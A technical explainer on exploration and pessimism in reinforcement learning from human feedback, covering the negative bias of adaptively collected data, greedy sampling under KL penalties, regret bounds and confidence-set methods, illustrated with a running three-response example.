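In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) show that the average observed result for every option is, in expectation, no higher than its true mean if two conditions hold. A better record must never make the learner less likely to sample an option, and the record of an option it passes over must not affect which of the others it picks. In their smallest example, the learner tries each of two options once, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. Suppose both options succeed half the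 time. In a quarter of cases option 1 fails and option 2 succeeds, so option 1 gets no second trial and its recorded success rate stays at zero. In all other cases option 1 gets a second trial, which on average pulls its recorded rate towards one half. Averaged over all cases, option 1's recorded rate is 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

This negative bias is compatible with the optimizer's curse, which is a positive bias in the estimate of whichever option looks best at the moment of choice. The negative bias appears when the estimate of a particular option is averaged over all the ways the data might have turned out, after the learner has corrected estimates that were too high by chance and left those that were too low uncorrected.

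Nie and colleagues compared greedy choice with a method that favours less-tested options, in simulations with three options whose true means were 2, 1.5 and 1. The bias in the best option's estimate quickly disappeared with the second method but levelled off below zero under greedy choice, because in some runs the learner had stopped choosing the best option after unlucky results.

### When greedy choice escapes

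The third premise is the weakest for reward models because they generalise, so labels on one response can change the score of another. Slivkins and colleagues worked out when such connections are enough for a greedy learner to succeed if it considers a finite set of possible value assignments. The obstacle is what they call a decoy, an assignment that the learner cannot rule out in advance, in which an option that is actually inferior ranks first and has exactly its true value.

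In the running example, the values 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C form a decoy. They make A the best response and give A its true value, so experience with A can never show that they are wrong. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each option, greedy choice has some chance, possibly a very small one, of settling permanently on the response that is best under the decoy. If there is no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically. For example, a learner that knew in advance that the best response was worth 1.6 would face no decoy, because A's value of 1.0 would show that a better response existed.

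Slivkins and colleagues regard the cases where greedy choice works as easy problems, on which any reasonable algorithm would succeed. They find that greedy choice fails on almost every instance of several standard reward structures, including linear ones, when there is only one context, equivalent to a single prompt. A linear greedy learner can succeed if the contexts vary enough.

Having many good options also helps greedy choice. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) attributes some of the known successes of greedy choice to "free" exploration when there are very many options. The learner moves on from each option that disappoints until it finds one that keeps performing well, and losing a few good options along the way matters little if many remain. An open-ended request, such as one for a birthday message, may have many good responses, unlike a question with one correct answer.

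Users who try several prompts and keep the best result, as someone who wants a CV might, may not supply the missing exploration either. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, analysed a simple model with two options whose success rates are unknown. Every user sees all earlier results, makes a fixed number of attempts that each take a little effort, and explores only as far as it serves their own interests. However large that fixed number is, there is a positive probability that users try the better option only a limited number of times and then give up on it. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users, whether they care about their total, best or worst result. Randomness matters here, because if each option always gave the same reward and users kept the better of two attempts, the first user would try both and learn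 which was better.

### TAMER and the informed trainer

TAMER, an early system that learned from human feedback, also chose greedily, and it worked well. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced the system, in which a trainer watches a software agent and rewards or punishes its behaviour. The agent learns to predict the trainer's reaction to each possible action, then takes the action with the best predicted reaction.

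Knox and Stone found that greedy choice explored enough for many tasks. A good trainer keeps punishing an unwanted action until its predicted reward falls below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. They add that the agent needs another way of choosing if the trainer doesn't know about some actions or cannot value them. Knox, Glass and colleagues report in *How humans teach agents* that every TAMER agent up to that point had been greedy.

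Choosing actions that the agent considers inferior can also affect how much feedback its trainer gives. In an experiment with the game Tetris, the agent played less greedily when feedback became less frequent. This led trainers to give more, although the effect on the agent's eventual performance was unclear.

TAMER's success depends on a kind of feedback that comparisons do not provide. A trainer who knows of a better option, C, can punish A for falling short of it. In RLHF, a labeller who compares A with a worse response, B, will choose A even if both are disappointing, and cannot report that C is better until C is shown to a labeller.

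### How much one comparison can teach

Even when the policy produces a new response, its label may carry little information. If the response wins with probability p, the label's information is p(1 − p), which shrinks quickly as the comparison becomes more one-sided.

| Gap in value | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
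| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 5,500 |

By this measure two identical responses would form an ideal pair, since each wins half the time. But a reward model has to learn which features of a response people value, and identical responses have no differing features. If the score is a weight multiplied by a single feature φ, one comparison adds

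p(1 − p) · (φ(y₁) − φ(y₂))²

to the information about that weight. The second factor is zero when the responses are the same. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies this theory to reward modelling, concludes that pairs should cover a wide range of differences in features while keeping the outcome uncertain.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, criticise online methods that compare the current policy's response with one from the reference policy. Once the current policy is much better, even its mediocre responses win nearly every time. Suppose two of its responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and the reference response has a reward of 0. The two responses win 99.3% and 99.8% of their comparisons with the reference, so finding out which is better takes a great many labels. When they are compared directly with each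 other, the better one wins 73% of the time.

Chen and colleagues calculate the error in an estimated reward gap as roughly the error in the predicted choice probability, p, divided by p(1 − p). For an evenly matched pair, an error of 0.001 in the probability shifts the gap by 0.004, but at a gap of 5 the same error shifts it by 0.15. Earlier guarantees for online RLHF therefore require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

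### Loss of diversity

Drawing both responses from the current policy avoids the weak opponent, but it works only while those responses still differ. Optimisation tends to make them more alike. If the objective is expected reward alone, at least one optimal policy always gives the same response to a given prompt. A KL penalty only partly offsets this tendency.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, demonstrated the effect in an experiment with one prompt and two possible answers. The initial model gave the first answer with probability 0.77 and the second with probability 0.23. In the simulated population, two thirds preferred the first answer and one third the second. Xu and colleagues trained the model with a basic reinforcement learning method and KL penalties of various strengths. The model came to give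 the first answer almost every time. A stronger penalty could stop the second answer from becoming rarer, but only by keeping its probability near the initial 0.23, below the one third of the population who preferred it.

This loss of variety also leaves labellers with fewer useful comparisons. Two independent draws from the initial model differ 35% of the time. Once a model gives one answer with probability 0.99, they differ only 2% of the time, and the other 98% of comparisons would pair an answer with itself. A two-answer experiment cannot establish how quickly a large language model loses variety, but it illustrates why Chen and colleagues object to what they call passive exploration, in which the learner relies entirely on the policy's own randomness to find new responses.

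### Searching for responses that already score well

A policy can also fail to find a good response that the reward model would score correctly. This is a search problem, so new labels may not fix it.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for policy gradient methods, which include proximal policy optimisation. These methods make little progress when all the sampled responses score about the same. The reward variance measures how much the scores differ, and equals half the average squared difference in score between two responses drawn from the policy. If an excellent response scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the policy produces the excellent response once in a thousand attempts, the reward variance is only about 0.001.

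Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, because the scores can be in the right order but nearly equal. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

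One experiment tested the theory with a gold model and a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. It compared six reward models: five trained on gold labels, and a sixth made by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. On a common scale, the compressed model had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. It ranked every pair correctly, yet the policy trained with it improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. Six reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Accuracy also mattered more in longer training, where gold scores levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, for policies trained with the five learned models.

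In the running example, better search would not make the policy choose C. C's score is wrong, so a more efficient optimiser would only reach B sooner. Labels on the policy's own responses can help with both search and scoring. When Razin and colleagues trained a reward model entirely on such responses, it ranked 66% of new pairs from the policy correctly and had a reward variance of 0.63. A model trained only on responses from other sources ranked 59% correctly and had a variance of 0.31, even though it was more accurate on pairs from those other sources, by 76% to 63%.

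Multiplying every score by a constant is an easier way to raise the variance, but it also changes the best policy. Doubling the scores quadruples the variance and has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so the policy moves further from the reference policy based on the same uncertain estimates.

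## When a randomised greedy policy explores enough

A policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward never returns to C. A KL-penalised greedy policy samples its responses, so it still produces some with lower estimates. These samples can therefore correct the estimate of an underrated response without deliberate exploration, if that response turns up often enough.

How often the policy produces C depends on β. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and new labels have brought B's estimate down to its true value of 0.2. A has the highest estimate, 1.0, and C's is still 0.4. With β = 1, greedy sampling produces C about 27% of the time, so C gets a new comparison in roughly every fourth round. As its estimate rises, the policy produces it more often. With β = 0.1, C's probability is only about 0.25%, and the first new comparison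 takes 400 rounds on average, rising to about 160,000 with β = 0.05.

### What KL-regularised regret counts

Most of the theory evaluates greedy sampling by its KL-regularised regret. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines this regret using the KL-penalised objective J, with true values in place of estimates. The regret in one round is J(π*) − J(π), where π is the learner's current policy and π* maximises J. This equals β · KL(π ‖ π*), so the regret is zero once the learner's policy matches π*, even though π* is random and sometimes gives inferior responses.

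The running example shows how much the choice of yardstick matters. The table gives the loss per round once the estimates for A and B are right, first while C is still underrated and then after its estimate is corrected.

| β | Estimate of C | KL-regularised regret | Average loss from not always giving C | Loss if the top-ranked response is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
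| 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0 |

With β = 1, a learner that knows every value exactly still loses 0.38 per round compared with always giving C, and KL-regularised regret excludes this loss. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularised regret may not perform well on ordinary regret.

### A floor under every probability

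Earlier algorithms with strong guarantees for RLHF adjusted their estimates up or down to allow for uncertainty. Wu and colleagues proved that greedy sampling matches their rate of regret without any adjustment. The proof uses a simple property of the KL-penalised policy. Suppose all values and estimates lie between 0 and 1, and write η for 1/β. The factor exp(ηr̂) then lies between 1 and e^η. So does its average under the reference policy, which is the number that the formula divides by. It follows that

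e^(−η) ≤ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^η

No estimate, however wrong, can push a response's probability below e^(−η) times its reference probability. Greedy choice has no such floor.

If values span a wider range than 0 to 1, the range divided by β replaces η. The values in the running example span 1.4, so β = 1 corresponds to η = 1.4 and β = 0.1 to η = 14. Every response keeps a probability of at least 8% when β = 1, but this minimum falls to about one in 3.6 million when β = 0.1.

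Wu and colleagues show that the KL-regularised regret of greedy sampling over T rounds grows in proportion to log T, whereas the standard worst-case rate for bandits without a KL penalty is √T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. The logarithmic rate also holds when no single hidden value explains people's choices, where the best earlier result implied a rate of √T.

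Wu and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with six possible responses and η = 1. Greedy sampling and optimistic methods, which favour uncertain responses, learned at very similar rates, but greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret. This difference fits their bound, which contains an extra factor of e^η. They leave open whether this factor is necessary.

### Why the regret is only logarithmic

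*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a cleaner proof and a stronger result than Wu and colleagues. Their bound includes the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner can encounter new responses on which the reward functions that fit its past data still disagree. The new bound does not include the eluder dimension, which can be very large for a flexible reward model.

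In the simplest version, the learner observes a noisy score for each response it gives. It has a finite list of N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct, and in each round it adopts the candidate that best fits the data so far. The proof has three steps.

The first step relates regret to the error in the estimates. J flattens near its maximum, so a small mistake in the policy lowers J only slightly. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret in round t is at most η · S_t, where S_t is the average squared error of the current estimates, so halving the errors cuts this limit to a quarter. The average is over responses from a policy based on a blend of the estimated and true values.

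The second step shows that S_t shrinks. Standard statistical arguments limit the current reward function's total squared error, summed over the policies used in all past rounds, to 72 · log(2NT³/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. The average per past round is then at most this number divided by t − 1. But these are errors on responses from old policies, and S_t concerns a different one. Here the floor under the probabilities becomes useful. Each policy stays within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so any two of them differ by at most e^(2η) on any response. Hence

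S_t ≤ e^(2η) · 72 · log(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1)

The third step adds up the rounds. The sum of 1/(t − 1) from t = 2 to T is at most 1 + log T, so the total regret is of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ)

Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for Bradley-Terry comparisons between the current policy's response and one from the reference policy.

The factor e^(2η) is about 7.4 when η = 1 and about 485 million when η = 10. Even at η = 1 the other constants are large. For 5,000 rounds, five candidate functions and 95% confidence, the full formula allows a regret of about 156,000, while the first step already limits regret to 1 per round, or 5,000 in total. The formula improves on that trivial limit only after more than 300,000 rounds. A developer can use the theorem to understand how regret grows in the long run, but not to decide how many labels to buy.

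### Greedy sampling against upper-confidence exploration

The usual alternative is upper-confidence exploration, which adds a bonus to the estimated rewards of uncertain responses. Its bound contains the eluder dimension but has no exponential factor. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when e^(2η) · log T is smaller than the eluder dimension, which requires a strong KL penalty or a very flexible class of reward functions. As η grows, the exponential factor eventually makes greedy sampling's guarantee the weaker of the two.

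Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with upper-confidence exploration in a small simulation with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 10 random seeds for each of ten values of η between 0.5 and 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values of η. At large values it sometimes kept choosing inferior actions, and upper-confidence exploration did better. This reversal is in the direction expected from the theory, but we cannot infer from a problem with nine context-action pairs where it would occur for a language model.

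Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm when there are K options and a single context. If η is below √(T/K), every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least of order ηK · log(T/(η²K)). If η is larger, the lower bound is of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, as in a bandit with no penalty. With four options and a million rounds, the bound changes form at η = 500. An upper-confidence algorithm nearly matches both bounds, so the factor e^(2η) is avoidable, at least in this simple setting. The factor comes either from greedy sampling or from the method of proof.

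### Learning only which response is best

A developer who plans to use the reward model to select a single response does not need the right probabilities for all the others. Kang therefore defines regret in each round as the value that would be lost by using the response the reward model currently ranks first. The learner still collects its data by greedy sampling.

By this measure, the expected total regret of online learning never exceeds a fixed number, however many rounds there are. Offline, with n comparisons of responses from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially in n, so reaching a loss of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). Under the KL-regularised guarantee, the number is proportional to 1/ε. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the first number by about 2 and the second by 100.

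These results depend on the margin between the best response and the second best. If this margin is at least some fixed amount for every prompt, a reward function that ranks the wrong response first predicts people's choices measurably worse than the true function does. The chance that it still fits the data better shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the expected losses shrink like a geometric series and have a finite sum.

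The margin condition is strict because it must hold for every reward function the learner might fit, not just the true one. This requires knowing in advance that no prompt has two nearly equal best responses, but many prompts surely do. Kang argues that people may not reliably notice very small differences, but choosing the slightly worse response also loses little reward, so a weaker guarantee might hold without the condition.

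The fixed number can also be very large. For pairwise comparisons with centred scores between −B and B, Kang's bound grows like e^(8ηB), which exceeds 10 billion when η = 3 and B = 1.

Learning was much faster in Kang's simulation, which used six responses and η of 1, 2 or 3. The loss from the top-ranked response fell almost to zero well within 100 rounds at all three settings. But Kang chose the problem to have a clear winner, searching through randomly generated problems until the 47th, the first in which the best response led by at least 0.2 in all 20,000 contexts. The fitted class also included a function that scores all responses equally, so the experiment did not meet the theorem's margin condition.

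Kang's measure leaves out the losses people incur during learning. While the learner collects comparisons, people receive the sampled responses, including the bad ones.

### When the reference policy almost never gives the best response

All these proofs assume that the reference policy gives every response under consideration a nonzero probability. A language model formally meets this condition because its output layer never assigns a word a probability of exactly zero, but in practice a small enough probability is as bad as zero.

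Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent response with probability 10⁻⁶. That response is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the learner's scores are equal at the start. Until the excellent response appears, every labelled pair contains two equally good responses, and the policy stays at the reference. If each round draws two responses, the excellent one takes 500,000 rounds on average to appear, whatever β is. The total loss in KL-regularised value over those rounds, however, depends heavily on β.

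| β | How often the KL-penalised optimum gives the response | Regret per round before it appears | Regret over 500,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0000007 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002 | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 | 155,000 |

With β = 1, the optimal policy rarely chooses the response, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing by this measure. By the ordinary measure, the learner loses nearly 1 per round in all three cases.

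The right measure depends on why the developer penalises distance from the reference policy. A developer who values closeness itself, perhaps to keep the text fluent, can accept the small figure in the first row. But if the penalty is only there to protect against a faulty reward model, the developer would want to know about the excellent response, and low KL-regularised regret would be falsely reassuring.

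In the last row, greedy sampling does badly even by the KL-regularised measure. Showing this requires a lower bound, because regret can be small even when its upper bound is large. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) provides a lower bound for online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially in 1/β if the reference policy gives the best response too little probability. Kang shows that exact online DPO produces the same policies as greedy sampling with both responses drawn from the current policy, so the lower bound also applies to that form of greedy sampling.

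This is a worst case and does not apply when the reference policy regularly gives good responses. It also doesn't confirm the factor e^(2η). In the last row of the table, η is 20, so e^(2η) is about 2 × 10¹⁷, far more than the 500,000 rounds the learner has to wait.

### Learning from similar responses

The rare-response example assumes that labels on other responses provide no information about the rare one, but they may if the reward model generalises. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use this generalisation to remove the exponential factor.

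They describe each response by d numerical features and assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of this feature space. A number C_min measures the variation in the weakest direction. In each round, the greedy policy supplies one response and the exploration policy supplies its opponent. The regret is then at most of order

η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min

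Lee and colleagues also prove a bound of order √T that does not depend on η, so the guarantee remains useful even when the penalty is very weak. Their proof works for a wide range of penalties besides the KL divergence.

The feature-diversity assumption removes much of the need for deliberate exploration. Lee and colleagues describe such assumptions as standard and necessary for greedy methods. They suggest developers can approximate the condition by collecting responses from several language models, or from one model at different levels of randomness.

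However, the bound grows quickly with the number of features, d. If every feature vector has length at most 1, then 1/C_min is at least d, so the bound grows at least as fast as d⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features. This is better than an exponential factor only in some cases, and neither bound is small enough to be useful in practice for a large reward model.

### When no candidate reward function is correct

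Everything so far except the simulations assumes realisability, meaning that the true reward function is among those the learner can fit. The second step of Wang and colleagues' proof needs this assumption. The learner adopts the function with the smallest error on the data, and comparing it with the true function guarantees that its error is small. If the learner cannot fit the true function, part of the error may never go away. The proof then does not rule out a loss in every round, which the factor e^(2η) can magnify, and regret may grow in proportion to T.

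Reward models probably fail this assumption, given the systematic errors described earlier. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove regret bounds that quantify the effect of such a mismatch. They needed a new definition of the mismatch because the KL penalty changes the policy the learner is compared with. However, their algorithms are optimistic, so the results do not establish that greedy sampling would perform as well under the same mismatch.

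### Greedy sampling with a fixed set of labels

In offline learning, the policy's randomness cannot correct an underrated response, because nobody labels what the policy produces. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling still comes within ε of the best KL-regularised value using a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. Without a KL penalty, the number usually required is proportional to 1/ε².

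The proof again uses the limited distance between the policy and the reference. If the labelled data represent the reference policy's responses well, they also represent those of any policy within a factor of e^η of it. Wu and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under the reference policy and its frequency in the data. For the Bradley-Terry model, with N candidate reward functions, they require

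6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons. With C = 1, a thousand candidate functions, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, this is about 120,000 when η = 1 and about 78 trillion when η = 10.

These results therefore give little assurance to a learner that has weak regularisation and cannot get new labels. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) deals with decisions made over several steps and improves the guarantee by using pessimistic estimates. It adds that methods without pessimism can also avoid the exponential factor, but only when the problem has additional structure.

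## Pessimism, or choosing by a lower bound on value

A learner that can't get new labels can still account for uncertainty in its scores. Pessimism does this by scoring each response at a low but plausible value instead of the best estimate.

### Confidence sets and worst cases

A confidence set contains all the reward functions that fit the labels well enough to remain plausible. Statisticians construct it to contain the true reward function with a stated probability, often 95%. For any policy π, let L(π) be the lowest average value that any reward function in the set gives to the policy's responses. L(π) is a lower confidence bound, and the pessimistic rule picks the policy with the highest L(π).

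In the running example, the lower bounds are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.9 for C, so the pessimistic rule picks A. A is worth 0.6 less than the best response, C, while greedy choice picks B, which is worth 1.4 less than C. The pessimistic rule avoids B, which the reward model overrates, but it also passes over C, which the model underrates.

The guarantee behind the rule has a short proof. Let J(π) be the true average value of a policy, π* the best policy and π̂ the one the rule picks. If the true reward function is in the confidence set, then

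J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*)

The first inequality holds because a worst case over the set can't exceed the true value, and the second because the rule picks the highest lower bound. It follows that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*)

The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the lower bound underrates the best policy. This limit doesn't depend on uncertainty about any other policy, so a hundred barely tested responses can't cause the losses they do under greedy choice. The labelled data only have to represent the best policy's responses well, a condition researchers call single-policy coverage.

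The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*. In the running example, the comparison with C only shows that the loss is at most 2.5, because the data on C are poor, but the comparison with A shows that the rule's choice is at most 0.1 worse than A.

### Pessimism with human comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out this rule for Bradley-Terry comparisons. They assume the true reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y), where θ* is an unknown weight vector and φ(x, y) is a vector of d features of the prompt and response. The features usually come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. Maximum likelihood on n comparisons gives an estimate θ̂ of θ*.

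The accuracy of θ̂ depends on how the compared responses differed. The covariance of the feature differences records this:

Σ = average of (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))ᵀ

Σ is large in directions of feature space along which the compared responses often differed, and small in the others. If Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ w², where w is of order √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

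If some directions have no data, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. The confidence set contains every allowed weight vector that satisfies this inequality when substituted for θ*. It forms an ellipsoid around θ̂, stretched in the directions where the data are sparse.

The number γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), which measures the information in a single comparison. If rewards can differ by as much as 5, w is about 38 times larger than for evenly matched pairs, and the same guarantee requires about 1,400 times as many comparisons.

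The worst case over the ellipsoid has an exact formula:

L(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − w · √((φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄(π) − v))

Here φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v is a fixed reference vector, explained below. The first term is the estimated value and the second is the penalty for uncertainty. With one feature, the penalty is w · |φ̄(π) − v| / √Σ, which doubles if φ̄(π) is twice as far from v and halves if Σ quadruples.

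Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times the best policy's penalty. If the data cover the best policy equally well as the dataset grows, this gap shrinks as 1/√n. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. The guarantee extends to rankings, including InstructGPT's practice of splitting each ranking into pairs, and to comparisons between whole sequences of actions.

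### A problem that defeats greedy choice

Greedy choice has no such guarantee, which Zhu and colleagues prove with a problem that has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. A third feature is zero for every response and is there only to meet a technical condition. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of response 1 with response 2, and one comparison of response 2 with response 3.

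Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them many times gives an accurate estimate of its weight. Only the single comparison of responses 2 and 3 informs the first weight. Response 2 is worse than response 3 by 1 but has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, maximum likelihood sets the first weight to the largest value the model allows, about 1.36. The table shows this unlucky case with n at about 10,000 and ordinary 95% ranges.

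| Response | Features | True value | Estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Greedy choice picks response 1, which is worth 1.0 less than response 4. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.27 when n is large, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

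The pessimistic rule picks response 4. A single comparison can't rule out any allowed value of the first weight, and the lowest is about −1.46, so the lower bounds for responses 1 and 2 are far below zero. With fewer comparisons of responses 1 and 2, the range for response 4 would extend below zero and the rule would pick response 3, for a loss of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant divided by √n. In their simulations of the problem, with n between 10 and 500, this loss shrank towards zero as n increased, but the greedy policy's did not.

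Nobody labels response 4 in this problem, but the data still cover it because its only non-zero feature is the one in which responses 1 and 2 differ. Under a linear model, an unlabelled response can have a high lower bound if people have tested its features in other responses.

The failure of greedy choice requires a very lopsided dataset, in which responses 2 and 3 are compared only once, however large n becomes. If 1% of the comparisons were between those two, greedy choice would almost certainly avoid responses 1 and 2 by the time n reached 10,000. The theorem shows that a large dataset isn't enough by itself, but not how often real datasets have such gaps.

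### Why comparisons need a reference vector

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a penalty based on a response's own features can include uncertainty that has no effect on the choice. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them provides no information about the first weight. But that weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it can't affect which is better.

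Without a reference vector, the penalty for the first response is w · √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)). It grows without limit as λ shrinks towards zero, and is about 100w when λ = 0.0001. If the reference vector v is the second response's feature vector, the penalty depends only on the difference (0, 1) and is at most w.

Subtracting v never changes the greedy choice, because it lowers every estimate by the same amount. But it can change the pessimistic choice, because it alters the penalties by different amounts. If the learner in the running example measures everything relative to A, the lower bounds are 0 for A, −0.9 for B and −1.9 for C, and the rule picks A. If it measures everything relative to B, the bounds are −1.7 for A, 0 for B and about −2.8 for C, and the rule picks B, the worst response.

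The reference response always has a lower bound of zero, since its difference from itself is certain. The rule therefore chooses another response only when the data strongly indicate that it is better. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, so that the data cover as many differences from it as possible. In the running example, this would make A the reference.

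### Sequences of decisions

Pessimism came to human feedback from offline reinforcement learning, where the fixed dataset may be a set of past records, such as medical histories. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, divide the loss of any policy into three parts. For a single decision, they are:

- the estimate for the chosen option minus its true value, which they call spurious correlation
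- the true value of the best option minus its estimate, or intrinsic uncertainty
- the estimate for the best option minus the estimate for the chosen one, or optimisation error

For greedy choice in the running example, the three parts are 1.2, 1.2 and −1.0, which add up to the loss of 1.4. Replacing the estimates with the lower bounds changes the parts to −0.1, 2.5 and −1.8, and the loss falls to 0.6. Spurious correlation, which is another name for the optimizer's curse, can't be positive under pessimism as long as the intervals contain the true values.

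When each decision affects the next situation, errors can build up over the sequence. To limit this, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step, their algorithm estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty Γ for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest result. That result serves as the estimated future value one step earlier. The resulting policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur. For problems with a linear structure, they prove that this loss is unavoidable, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

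Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, extend the method to records of what a person chose to do, with no rewards or comparisons. They assume that the person is more likely to choose actions with a higher total of immediate and future reward, with probabilities similar to those of the Bradley-Terry model. Their method first estimates how likely the person is to take each action in each situation, then uses these probabilities to estimate the total value the person attaches to each action. Subtracting the estimated future value gives an estimate of the immediate reward. Pessimistic planning then uses this estimate, with a larger penalty to allow for its error.

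Li and colleagues' guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, and their bound on the loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded sequences. But the bound has an extra factor, absent when rewards are observed, that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For ten steps this factor is about 22,000, so matching the guarantee for observed rewards would require roughly 500 million times as many sequences. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce the factor.

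### Objections to pessimism

All these guarantees require the confidence set to contain the true reward function. Zhu and colleagues' set does so with high probability if the reward is linear in fixed features. For non-linear rewards, their error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and they list this as an open problem. They add that their algorithm may not be usable directly with neural networks, so developers have to rely on approximations, such as disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

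Many intervals are also less likely to all be correct than a single one. Three independent 95% intervals all contain their true values only 86% of the time. A learner would need intervals about twice as wide to cover a thousand responses at once with 95% confidence.

The choice can stay the same even if the intervals are somewhat wrong, though. In the running example, the rule avoids B as long as B's range is at least ±0.5, and the correct range is ±1.3. A learner that understates its uncertainty by half still picks A, although its lower bounds no longer hold with the stated confidence.

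Another complaint is that worst-case penalties can be larger than necessary. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) argue that an earlier penalty, designed to cover a whole class of reward functions, "over-penalizes" when each response has a separate value. Their replacement subtracts √(4 log(2K/δ)/N) from the estimate for a response with N labels, where K is the number of responses to a single prompt. With three responses, 95% confidence and ten labels, the penalty is 1.38, although rewards in their model never exceed 1. With a hundred labels, it falls to 0.44.

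Better statistics can make the penalties less harsh. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, describes penalties based on the variance estimated from the data, which are smaller than those that assume the largest possible variance. It calls the larger penalties "overly pessimistic". Zhu and colleagues' rule is also milder than it may seem, because it uses a single worst-case set of weights for the whole policy rather than a different one for each prompt. But no adjustment of the width would make the rule choose C in the running example, because C has a lower estimate than A and a wider interval.

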